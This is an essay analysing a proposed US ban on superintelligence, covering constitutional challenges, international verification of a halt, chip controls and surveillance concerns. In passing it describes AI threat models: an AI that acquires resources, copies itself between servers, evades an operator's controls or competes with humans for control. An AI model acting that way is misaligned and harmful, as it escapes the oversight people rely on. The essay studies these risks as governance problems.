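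The training-compute threshold looks like the legally safest part of the bill. It applies to every developer regardless of what its model outputs, and a company can calculate the number of operations before training starts. A court that thought the First Amendment applied at all would probably use intermediate scrutiny, and preventing mass death is clearly an important government interest. The developer's best argument would be that 10^25 operations is a poor measure of danger, but intermediate scrutiny does not require Congress to choose the best possible measure.

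The permanent prohibition on *building* superintelligence is also fairly secure against a free-speech claim, to the extent that it concerns what a system can do. Its vague definitions are a greater weakness, since courts struck down several state bans on fetal research for vagueness. The word "possess" is another problem, because a person with a forbidden model on a home computer would cite *Stanley*, where the Court said the state could not police a man's private library. But the same opinion said that governments could still punish the possession of guns and drugs, so the outcome would depend on whether the judge thought the model was more like a film or a weapon.

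The list of "precursor" traits is much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Hacking into computers is conduct, but a model deceives people by what it tells them and helps someone design a weapon by explaining how. Both traits could lead a judge to treat the law as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. The weapons trait might survive, because *Holder* gives Congress considerable room to prevent that kind of help. The deception trait probably would not, unless Congress rewrote it to cover only dangerous conduct, such as evading an operator's controls.

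The pause on deployment has a different defect, which is that it has no time limit. A developer could not release a finished model, even one with no dangerous abilities, until the new department was ready. If a model's release is speech, this is like telling a filmmaker to wait until the state has appointed a film board. Mark and Scher warn that, for a similar reason, outright moratoriums carry more legal risk than licensing. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the department a deadline and letting developers go to court if the department missed it. Once the department began approving models, its decisions would need the same protections, and it would have to give reasons for any refusal.

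The bill would be most vulnerable to a legal challenge if officials used it to stop people from publishing research. A court could avoid the problem by interpreting the bill as not covering papers. Congress would do better to exempt them explicitly, because a department charged with preventing superintelligence would have an obvious reason to worry about a paper explaining how to build it.

Much would also depend on the evidence Congress gathered before it voted. In *Holder* and the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted informed predictions about national security without waiting for the harm to occur. Congress could now offer METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack, which Mark and Scher did not have in 2025. It would still have to explain why those findings justify a permanent ban. The Justice Department, which took xAI's side in Colorado, would have to defend that explanation in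 court.

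## Whether governments would agree to a ban and keep to it

Even if the Sanders–Casar bill survived every lawsuit, it would bind only people and companies subject to American law, so it would also commit the United States to seek international agreements. Opponents who raise the feasibility objection doubt that other governments would sign such agreements or keep to them.

### When research moves abroad

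Marchant and Pope warned that scientists can escape a ban by leaving the country. Sometimes the prospect of a restriction is enough to make them leave. In 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge, where the work had public support. Research can also continue abroad without anyone emigrating, as the Dutch bird flu experiments would have under an American ban.

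How much a ban achieves without other countries depends on who would be hurt. People who object to reproductive cloning can get part of what they want from their own legislature, because a national ban protects the children who would have been born there through cloning, even if a foreign clinic offers the procedure. People who fear extinction from superintelligence need nearly every capable country to join, because a national ban adds little safety if another country builds one that nobody can control.

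AI developers may not have to move to avoid a ban, because they can rent computers in other countries. Chinese organizations have been able to use advanced chips this way, and on November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. An American developer under a ban could try the same.

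Muhammad Amir, who researches international security at Deakin University, thinks US chip controls have already shown the limits of this kind of restriction. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he writes that within a year of Washington tightening the controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were supposed to prevent. He concludes that the capability "migrated rather than disappeared".

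But China has replaced only part of what it lost. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times, though he was defending American policy. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that researchers at China's top AI labs say they trail American labs by months or more, and it calls the chip controls a big reason for the American lead. So restricting hardware seems to slow a determined country, but its AI may lag much less than its chips.

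### Why two rivals might both continue

Thierer (2023) gives the standard statement of the objection in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He argues that bans and pauses are futile because many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were improving theirs. He wants the United States to keep discussing dangerous uses with other governments, but also to make sure it can match any rival.

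The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of policy scholars at Georgia Tech, repeated the objection in June 2026, after Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The group doubts that the United States, China, Russia and other powers would trust one another enough to stop, or would let rivals inspect their most advanced technology. It adds that even if inspectors could detect every violation, nobody could force a large country to comply.

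In a simple model of the problem, two rival countries each decide whether to halt advanced AI or continue. The table gives one country's score for each combination of choices, and the rival's scores follow the same pattern. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| This country | Its rival | No inspections or penalties | Expected penalty of 2 for cheating | Shared fear of losing control |
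|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Continues | Halts | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Halts | Continues | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Continues | Continues | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both countries would be better off if both halted (3 each) than if both continued (1 each). But without inspections or penalties, each does better by continuing whatever its rival does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. So both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is essentially the situation that Thierer and the Internet Governance Project describe.

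### What would make a halt stable

Now suppose a country that cheats on a rival has a 50% chance of getting caught, and would lose 4 points in trade or through other retaliation if it were. The expected penalty is 2 points, which lowers the score for cheating from 4 to 2, below the 3 for keeping the agreement. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is 1 point here. Deterrence therefore requires both inspections that can find hidden violations and penalties for the countries that are caught.

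The Internet Governance Project is right that no world police force could punish the United States or China, but each can punish the other, most simply by resuming AI development. If it takes a year to discover the cheating, the cheater gains 1 point that year and loses 2 points in every later year, because both countries are racing again. The threat is credible because a country that finds its rival cheating would want to resume anyway. But the threat would not deter cheating if a one-year lead let the cheater dominate its rival permanently, as some people expect would happen with superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to discover the project well before it succeeded.

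Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss a harsher penalty, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. This would not require a treaty, but the projects' security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to see what was going on and interfere. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and favor a halt, rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

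The last column of the table assumes that both governments fear losing control of advanced AI, and that this fear takes 2 points from each country if either one continues. Under this assumption, a country whose rival has halted does better by halting too, even with no penalty for continuing. A shared fear could therefore replace much of the enforcement that a ban would otherwise need.

Neither penalties nor fear would necessarily start a halt. In the last two columns, a country that expects its rival to continue does better by continuing too. So two countries that would both keep to a halt might go on racing because neither expects the other to stop. Inspections would help here even without penalties, because each government could see that the other had stopped.

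A stronger fear could also solve this problem. Suppose each project adds its own danger, so that with two projects both countries lose 4 points instead of 2. A country would then score −3 if both raced and −2 if it alone halted. A government that believed this would stop even if its rival did not. So it matters whether leaders think that their own AI may escape control or only that somebody's may.

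### How inspectors could check a halt

Thierer also argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. He quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who points out that data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses. The world's nuclear arsenal has shrunk from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but Thierer thinks nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties rather than the expense of the weapons. He expects material costs to limit the spread of software much less.

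Villasenor's contrast fits small AI models better than the largest ones. Developers of the largest models need many thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few dozen advanced factories. ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips even if, as Amir objects, nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures governments might use and give what they call preliminary grades for how ready the technology is for each. They see no technological hurdle to 15, expect 12 to need significant work, and say the other eight lack even working prototypes.

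Governments could start with the sales records of chip manufacturers and distributors, which would show where most chips went. Each country would then declare its large data centers, and inspectors would visit to compare the chips there with the records. Between visits, cameras or resident monitors could watch for changes. Governments could also close chip factories, and their rivals could confirm this from satellite images and electricity use. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for tracking shipments, inspecting data centers and verifying factory closures as ready.

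It is much harder to check what a working data center is doing. If a treaty allowed medical research but prohibited training a more capable model, inspectors would have to distinguish the two without learning every company's secrets. Barnett and colleagues think software monitoring would be relatively easy to evade, and they give their lowest grade to software monitoring and to chips with built-in controls.

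A total halt is easier to verify than a selective one, because inspectors only have to confirm that the machines are off. A moratorium on making new AI chips, one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues propose, would be easier still to verify, since rivals would only need to know that the factories had stopped. But hospitals and universities would also have to go without those chips. Defenders of liberty want a ban to forbid as little as possible, which would make it harder to verify.

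A low compute threshold makes inspection harder too. At the training speed assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, about 3,200 of these chips could reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in three months. They would use roughly 5 megawatts of power, including cooling. Satellites could spot the world's largest data centers, but they could not distinguish a building with 3,200 AI chips from an ordinary data center. Inspectors would have to rely on chip records, and even those would become less useful if training came to require fewer chips.

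### Why biology is harder to check

Dangerous biology research usually doesn't require a factory that costs billions of dollars. Virologists work with incubators, centrifuges and freezers, which hospitals, universities and vaccine companies own all over the world. They can start with a small amount of virus, because it copies itself. An inspector could visit a laboratory doing banned research and see nothing to distinguish the work from a vaccine project.

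Cloning is even easier to hide, because an attempt wouldn't show up in satellite images or electricity bills. A scientist who wanted to clone a human embryo would need eggs, a good microscope and very fine needles, all of which a fertility clinic already has.

Governments could exert control over biology at some points. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and only a few dozen laboratories have the highest level of containment. But a laboratory can buy a small machine to make its own DNA, and the Dutch team that worked on bird flu used a laboratory one level below the highest. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system to cover such work.

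Governments have less reason to race in some areas of biology than in AI. Cloning babies would not give a country a military advantage, so the prisoner's dilemma does not describe reproductive cloning well. Attempts to negotiate a UN treaty against it failed mainly because governments disagreed about medical research, not because they were afraid of falling behind. Research on dangerous pathogens is more like AI, since a government may worry that its rivals will learn how to make a weapon before it learns how to defend against one.

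### What the United States and China said in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI ban, both acknowledged AI's dangers in 2026, but neither offered to stop developing it. They agreed to hold formal talks on AI when President Trump visited China in May, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In September, Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He also told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

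Trump's officials were more accommodating in private. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The governments agreed to set up a channel for this when President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that it used this term because Trump wants people to call AI "super intelligence". A treaty banning superintelligence would need to define the term very carefully if one party used it for all AI.

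Trump still ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year. On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day later he said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

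The one specific result was an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may hold anyway. Amir had argued that such a rule requires little trust, because a military that lets machines escalate a conflict endangers itself first. A halt to AI development would require much more trust unless both governments came to see development itself as equally dangerous to them.

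China's internet regulator first included the danger of losing control of AI in a safety framework in September 2024, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The regulator wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for a slowdown. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view.

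China refuses to stop because a halt now would leave it behind, which is a different reason from America's. Mint reports that the people who build and regulate China's leading models do not intend to slow down while American companies keep improving theirs. In December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, rejected limits that would hold back AI in general, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. His position might overlap with Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement.

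America's lead also weakens the argument that a temporary pause would let other countries overtake it. If the lead is really a year, the United States could stop for six months and remain ahead. Under a permanent American ban, other countries would eventually catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

### Agreements among other countries

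On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, according to the dpa-AFX report *KI-Risiken*. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not on the list of signatories. Bessent also took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while The Next Web reported that Google and Meta did not.

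The signatories promised to develop a common way to evaluate advanced models, including for loss of control, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to interrupt their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). These measures would be useful in a halt, but the announced commitments don't require anyone to stop. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

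Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Bringing all countries into one framework may be difficult. In July China launched an AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A ban that left existing American systems running while forbidding anyone to build better ones would invite the same complaint.

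The Trump administration has meanwhile preferred an accord with companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors who answer to American companies would not reassure Beijing, but their methods might later help international inspectors.

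### Unwilling or unable

The claim that governments *will not* agree to a halt is different from the claim that they *could not* verify one. The 2026 record supports the first claim for now, but political positions can change fast. Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to promising joint guardrails in little more than two months. That was only a change in rhetoric, but a serious accident could change far more. Thierer's prediction that many nations would never agree is therefore much less certain than his observation that they have not agreed so far.

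Verification takes longer to change, because somebody has to track the chips, train the inspectors and design the hardware. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development, before they decide whether to use it. They argue that it would also help against terrorism, so even people who doubt that AI will escape control have a reason to want it. If governments wait for a crisis before they start tracking chips, they may be willing to stop but unable to tell whether others have stopped.

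The Internet Governance Project doubts that preparation will help much. Its members once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and they found it harder to get rival states to commit than to work out what to do. This is a fair concern about a full treaty, but the United States could begin tracking chip shipments without China's consent, and each country can study how to verify a halt without promising to join one.

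## Whether enforcing a ban would require mass surveillance

Counting chips and inspecting data centers would hardly affect most people, but these measures work only as long as training a dangerous AI system takes a large data center. If a few people could eventually train one in a rented office, the police would have to watch many people to enforce a ban. Some opponents conclude that a lasting ban would require giving governments powers that free people should refuse them.

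### From cheap training to a police state

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2023. He objected to an indefinite pause and was much less sure about a brief one. (Peter Barnett of MIRI, who studies how to verify a halt, is a different person.)

Matthew Barnett argues that countries would be tempted to cheat on a pause in building advanced AI. Most governments would like a high minimum tax on capital, but tax havens survive because a country that undercuts the others attracts their money. A country that built advanced AI while everyone else abstained would gain far more, and within a decade might be richer than the rest of the world combined. Barnett therefore thinks that only a very strong international regime, probably a world government, could maintain a pause for long, and that it might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

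Training also keeps getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. He inferred from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and that much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. Once somebody had trained such a system, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it at home, since a brain needs only 12 watts.

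In his view, making chips scarce would not help for long. If a ban raised their price elevenfold, normal progress might cancel the increase in about a decade. (He may be too pessimistic here, because chipmakers with fewer customers would have less money to spend on progress.)

His last step concerns ideas for better training methods, which come largely from small experiments and from papers that researchers post online. To stop both, a government would need monitoring on an unprecedented scale and police who kept people from exchanging what is "ordinarily considered free speech". He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the damage might outlast the pause.

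Matthew Barnett admitted that this conclusion was uncertain, and he agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. But he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The Hugging Face attack has since provided some of the evidence about real systems that he found missing, though it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

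Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued the same year that a pause could be dangerous whether or not it was worldwide. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause. If only some countries paused, she expected developers to go underground or rent computers abroad, and thought the countries that had paused would have a motive to attack those that hadn't. If governments stopped AI everywhere, she feared that the institutions enforcing the pause would make permanent tyranny more likely, which she considered an existential catastrophe. She also believed that alignment research was going well, so she expected little benefit from a pause. Someone who expects extinction without a pause could share her fear of tyranny and still accept that risk.

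### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, had already described the same problem for technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments get much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

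Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and batteries. The threat of prison would deter most people, but if one person in a million still wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 attackers. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal, so they would have to catch each attacker during the preparations.

To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. He calculates that governments could monitor everyone in the world for $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

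Bostrom also warns that such a system could help despots survive, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. A world government would add a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show that something better was possible. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*).

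Bostrom does, however, call protection from "black balls", technologies that would by default destroy civilization, "a considerable reason" for more surveillance and stronger global governance. He says the strength of this reason depends on how probable his hypothesis is. He also discusses building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because governments might have only days to react to a dangerous discovery. He concedes that even an idle system could make oppression more likely. A critical essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, accepts that his argument is only "pro-tanto", meaning that other reasons might outweigh it.

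Enforcing a ban on frontier AI would not yet require anything like Bostrom's "freedom tags", the cameras and microphones he imagines everyone wearing, because individuals can't afford to train it. A pathogen that one skilled person could make in an ordinary laboratory would be much closer to his hypothetical nuclear bomb that is easily made from materials such as glass. If such a pathogen were possible, Bostrom would regard a country that refused to monitor its citizens as a danger to everyone else, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy.

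Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, made a religious version of the police-state argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. Before the lectures, Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reported that he expected the Antichrist to use fear of AI, nuclear war and climate change to justify unprecedented surveillance and control. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him saying that the Antichrist would promise "peace and safety". He named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who "argue for world government to stop science". He repeated the lectures in Rome, near the Vatican, in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

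Theology aside, Thiel claims that people who want power will exploit the fear of catastrophe. Some have, but a particular fear may still be justified. He is also unfair to Bostrom, who calls a general halt to technological research a non-starter and discusses surveillance as a way to make further research safe. Surveillance can also grow without any ban on research. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find the technology of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, useful.

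### How long chip controls would last

Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $1 billion today, and that chip controls stop working once it costs $100,000, which a small group could raise. The cost then has to fall by a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 halvings. Matthew Barnett's rates were roughly one halving every 2.5 years from cheaper hardware and one every nine months from better algorithms, or 0.4 + 1.33 = 1.73 halvings a year. At that rate, chip controls would stop working after about 13.3 / 1.73 = 7.7 years.

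More recent estimates mostly give faster rates. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the price of chips for a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, halving every 1.9 years. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

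| What continues | Years until $1 billion becomes $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2023 rates: hardware and algorithms | 7.7 |
| 2023 rates: algorithms only | 10 |
| 2023 rates: hardware only | 33 |
| Recent rates: hardware, and algorithms at 60× a year | 2.1 |
| Recent rates: hardware, and algorithms at 3× a year | 6.3 |
| Recent rates: algorithms only, at 3× a year | 8.4 |
| Recent rates: hardware only | 26 |

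These calculations assume that recent trends continue for years, and the range for algorithmic progress is enormous. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a ban, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the ban slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the cost would take about 12 years to fall to $100,000. But AI systems that did the research themselves could speed up the improvement.

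At every rate in the table, stopping progress in hardware adds about two years at most, while stopping progress in algorithms adds about 20 or more. A ban that regulates only chips would therefore probably be temporary. To make a ban last, governments would have to restrict research, the activity closest to speech.

A secret project would not have to wait for the cost to fall to $100,000. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith considers a project with a tenth of the computing power of a leading developer that has paused. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months, the secret project catches up with the paused developer in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the computing power, it takes about four and a half years.

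### Watching the researchers

Peter Barnett, who favors restraint, accepts that chip controls are not enough. He thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research. He hopes they could restrict only research that makes AI more capable in general, and suggests they keep track of the researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

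Enforcing a ban would mean monitoring the relatively few people who can now advance the frontier, which is not mass surveillance. They would face scrutiny like that accepted by people with security clearances, who chose their jobs knowing the terms. But an AI researcher who had always published freely would have to submit to monitoring or find another career. Separately, American courts would presume that an order against publishing a paper was unconstitutional.

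The group of people who can advance the frontier of AI research might not stay small. It is small partly because experiments take so many chips, and more people could contribute if experiments needed fewer. Peter Barnett acknowledges that interviewing human researchers would achieve little if AI systems could do the research.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country. Governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a government that seriously tried to stop illegal AI research could deter most of it. He worries much more about the surveillance it would take for governments to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was running a secret project. He calls this surveillance "extremely scary", and much scarier than what chip controls require.

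The amount of surveillance a ban requires depends on how many violations society can tolerate. If a few small illegal projects would do limited damage, ordinary policing is enough, as it is for most crimes. If a single project could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, enforcement has to be nearly perfect. Supporters who describe the most extreme danger therefore have the strongest reason for a ban, but they also have the most difficulty showing that it could be enforced without intrusive surveillance.

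### Regulating factories instead of citizens

Alexander defends Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, proposed in July 2026. In the group's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Alexander argues that people who predict a police state have overlooked ordinary industrial regulation.

*Introducing Plan A* proposes that chip factories, their customers and data centers register with the government and submit to inspections. The United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's chips. The proposal says that the United States could then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. Eventually the chips would contain software that let either country stop them at any time.

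Alexander compares these rules to America's controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. The government inspects the factories and pharmacies and records each sale. This annoys doctors and patients and occasionally contributes to shortages, but it has not created a police state. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in America.

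A ban would not require people to license their laptops. Frontier models are trained on specialized chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and ordinary devices work together poorly. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. That makes the risk from ordinary devices low for now, but better algorithms would reduce the share needed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would fall to 0.02–0.04% in five years, which is probably still more than a million machines.

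Plan A would also require companies to publish their research on algorithms, so that no single company or government could monopolize it. This would avoid the censorship that Matthew Barnett feared, but secret projects could use the published research too, so chip controls might not stay effective for as long.

Alexander concedes that the plan would restrict freedom somewhat. It would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. But he thinks companies may stop giving away such expensive systems anyway. He adds that several of the controls people call dystopian already exist. For example, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities, and few people noticed.

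The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let governments read nearly everything people ask AI to do, because it would route almost all use of AI through data centers that governments could monitor. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all depend on AI, access to those data centers would give governments access to much of everyone's thinking. The plan promises some consumers that nobody will keep their conversations. But according to the critique, the firm version of that promise covers computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips, while the plan allows the equivalent of 100 billion with no such promise. A government could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan.

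One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped the ban on open weights, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. Alexander points out that companies already monitor what their users say. Before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police.

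That example shows that some surveillance exists, but it doesn't show that giving governments a direct connection would be harmless. The critique is right that chip controls could expose people's conversations even if they left their homes alone. But much of this monitoring is needed because Plan A lets AI become far more capable under supervision. A stricter ban, which stopped development at today's models, might be less intrusive in this respect. It could let people keep using those models and check only for new training runs, if engineers found a reliable way to distinguish training from use.

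### If the ban is temporary

Supporters can also answer that a ban only needs to last until researchers know how to make advanced AI safe. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably use chip controls to prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, but he doubts they could do it for decades, because of progress in algorithms. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable, since researchers would make the easiest safety discoveries first.

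This reply works well for a pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, if Congress sets a deadline for the pause. It does not work for the permanent part of the bill, which would have to remain enforceable through every advance in chips and algorithms. Judging by the calculations above, Congress would then have to choose between letting the ban fail and monitoring more people.

Temporary measures can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. Matthew Barnett expects the same of an AI pause, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. He doubts that developers could provide such proof for decades if a law required it.

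Carlsmith wants a different standard for lifting a pause. Governments would keep comparing the danger of going ahead with the danger of waiting, including the chance that secret projects were catching up. That would prevent the pause from lasting longer than needed, but officials would need wide discretion to apply the standard.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Governments have controlled uranium and plutonium for decades without monitoring the general public. International inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants in many countries, and most people who live nearby never notice. Peter Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite their deep distrust of each other.

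Frontier AI has a bottleneck somewhat like that of nuclear weapons, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. But even at the slower recent rate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by about two-thirds each year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen like this. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235 as roughly enough for a weapon. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about 100 grams after five years, and today's inspections would not work.

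Nuclear controls have also stayed light partly because enriching uranium has remained difficult. Bostrom thinks it would be sensible to discourage research on laser enrichment, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify making bombs easier to build. The nuclear example therefore supports combining chip controls with narrow limits on research, but is poor evidence that chip controls alone would be enough.

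### Tyranny without a ban

Without a ban, AI would become more powerful and make surveillance cheaper, so ordinary life today is the wrong baseline for the police-state argument. Freedom tags, for example, would be useless without software to interpret billions of recordings, because no government could hire enough people to watch them. Existing AI can do some of that work, so a ban would not remove the danger, but it might prevent the development of much better tools for controlling people.

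AI could also concentrate power in other ways. Alexander thinks the current race will probably end with one company far ahead, after which the company and its government might merge their interests or fight for control. Either way, ordinary people would have little say. Plan A is meant to prevent this by spreading computing power and research around. It forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, based in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

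Carlsmith agrees that power could concentrate with or without a ban, and he doesn't think restraint is always the safer choice. He worries most about plans in which a single project develops AI for everyone, or one country uses overwhelming military power to stop the rest. He also fears that democracies might hold back and let authoritarian governments catch up. A treaty between rivals who can inspect each other seems much less dangerous than a ban enforced by one country with its own advanced AI.

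### Why waiting makes enforcement harsher

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett agrees with the police-state argument that controlling AI could become extremely intrusive, but he takes this as a reason to start early. The paper examines which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to.

To enforce a ban on training frontier models, governments would have to watch only large data centers, because training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Running a model takes only a few chips, so if someone has already trained one that is dangerous to use, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

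Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no known method would let a government prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Peter Barnett thinks authorities would at least have to monitor what the developer ran and watch for anyone smuggling the weights out. After a public release, it might be impossible to stop people from using the model.

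Other developments would also make enforcement harsher. If developers learned to train a large model on many small clusters connected by the internet, governments might start monitoring smaller clusters. They might also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign intelligence agencies to the search. If a dangerous AI could copy itself from server to server, governments might consider shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, though even these measures might fail.

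Peter Barnett therefore recommends taking cheaper steps now. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking machines in a few countries. They would also limit direct purchases by small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centers. Supporters of a right to compute have reason to object to this last step. People would need a company's permission to do work they might have done on their own machines, and the company could keep records of it, although the step would not put cameras in anyone's home.

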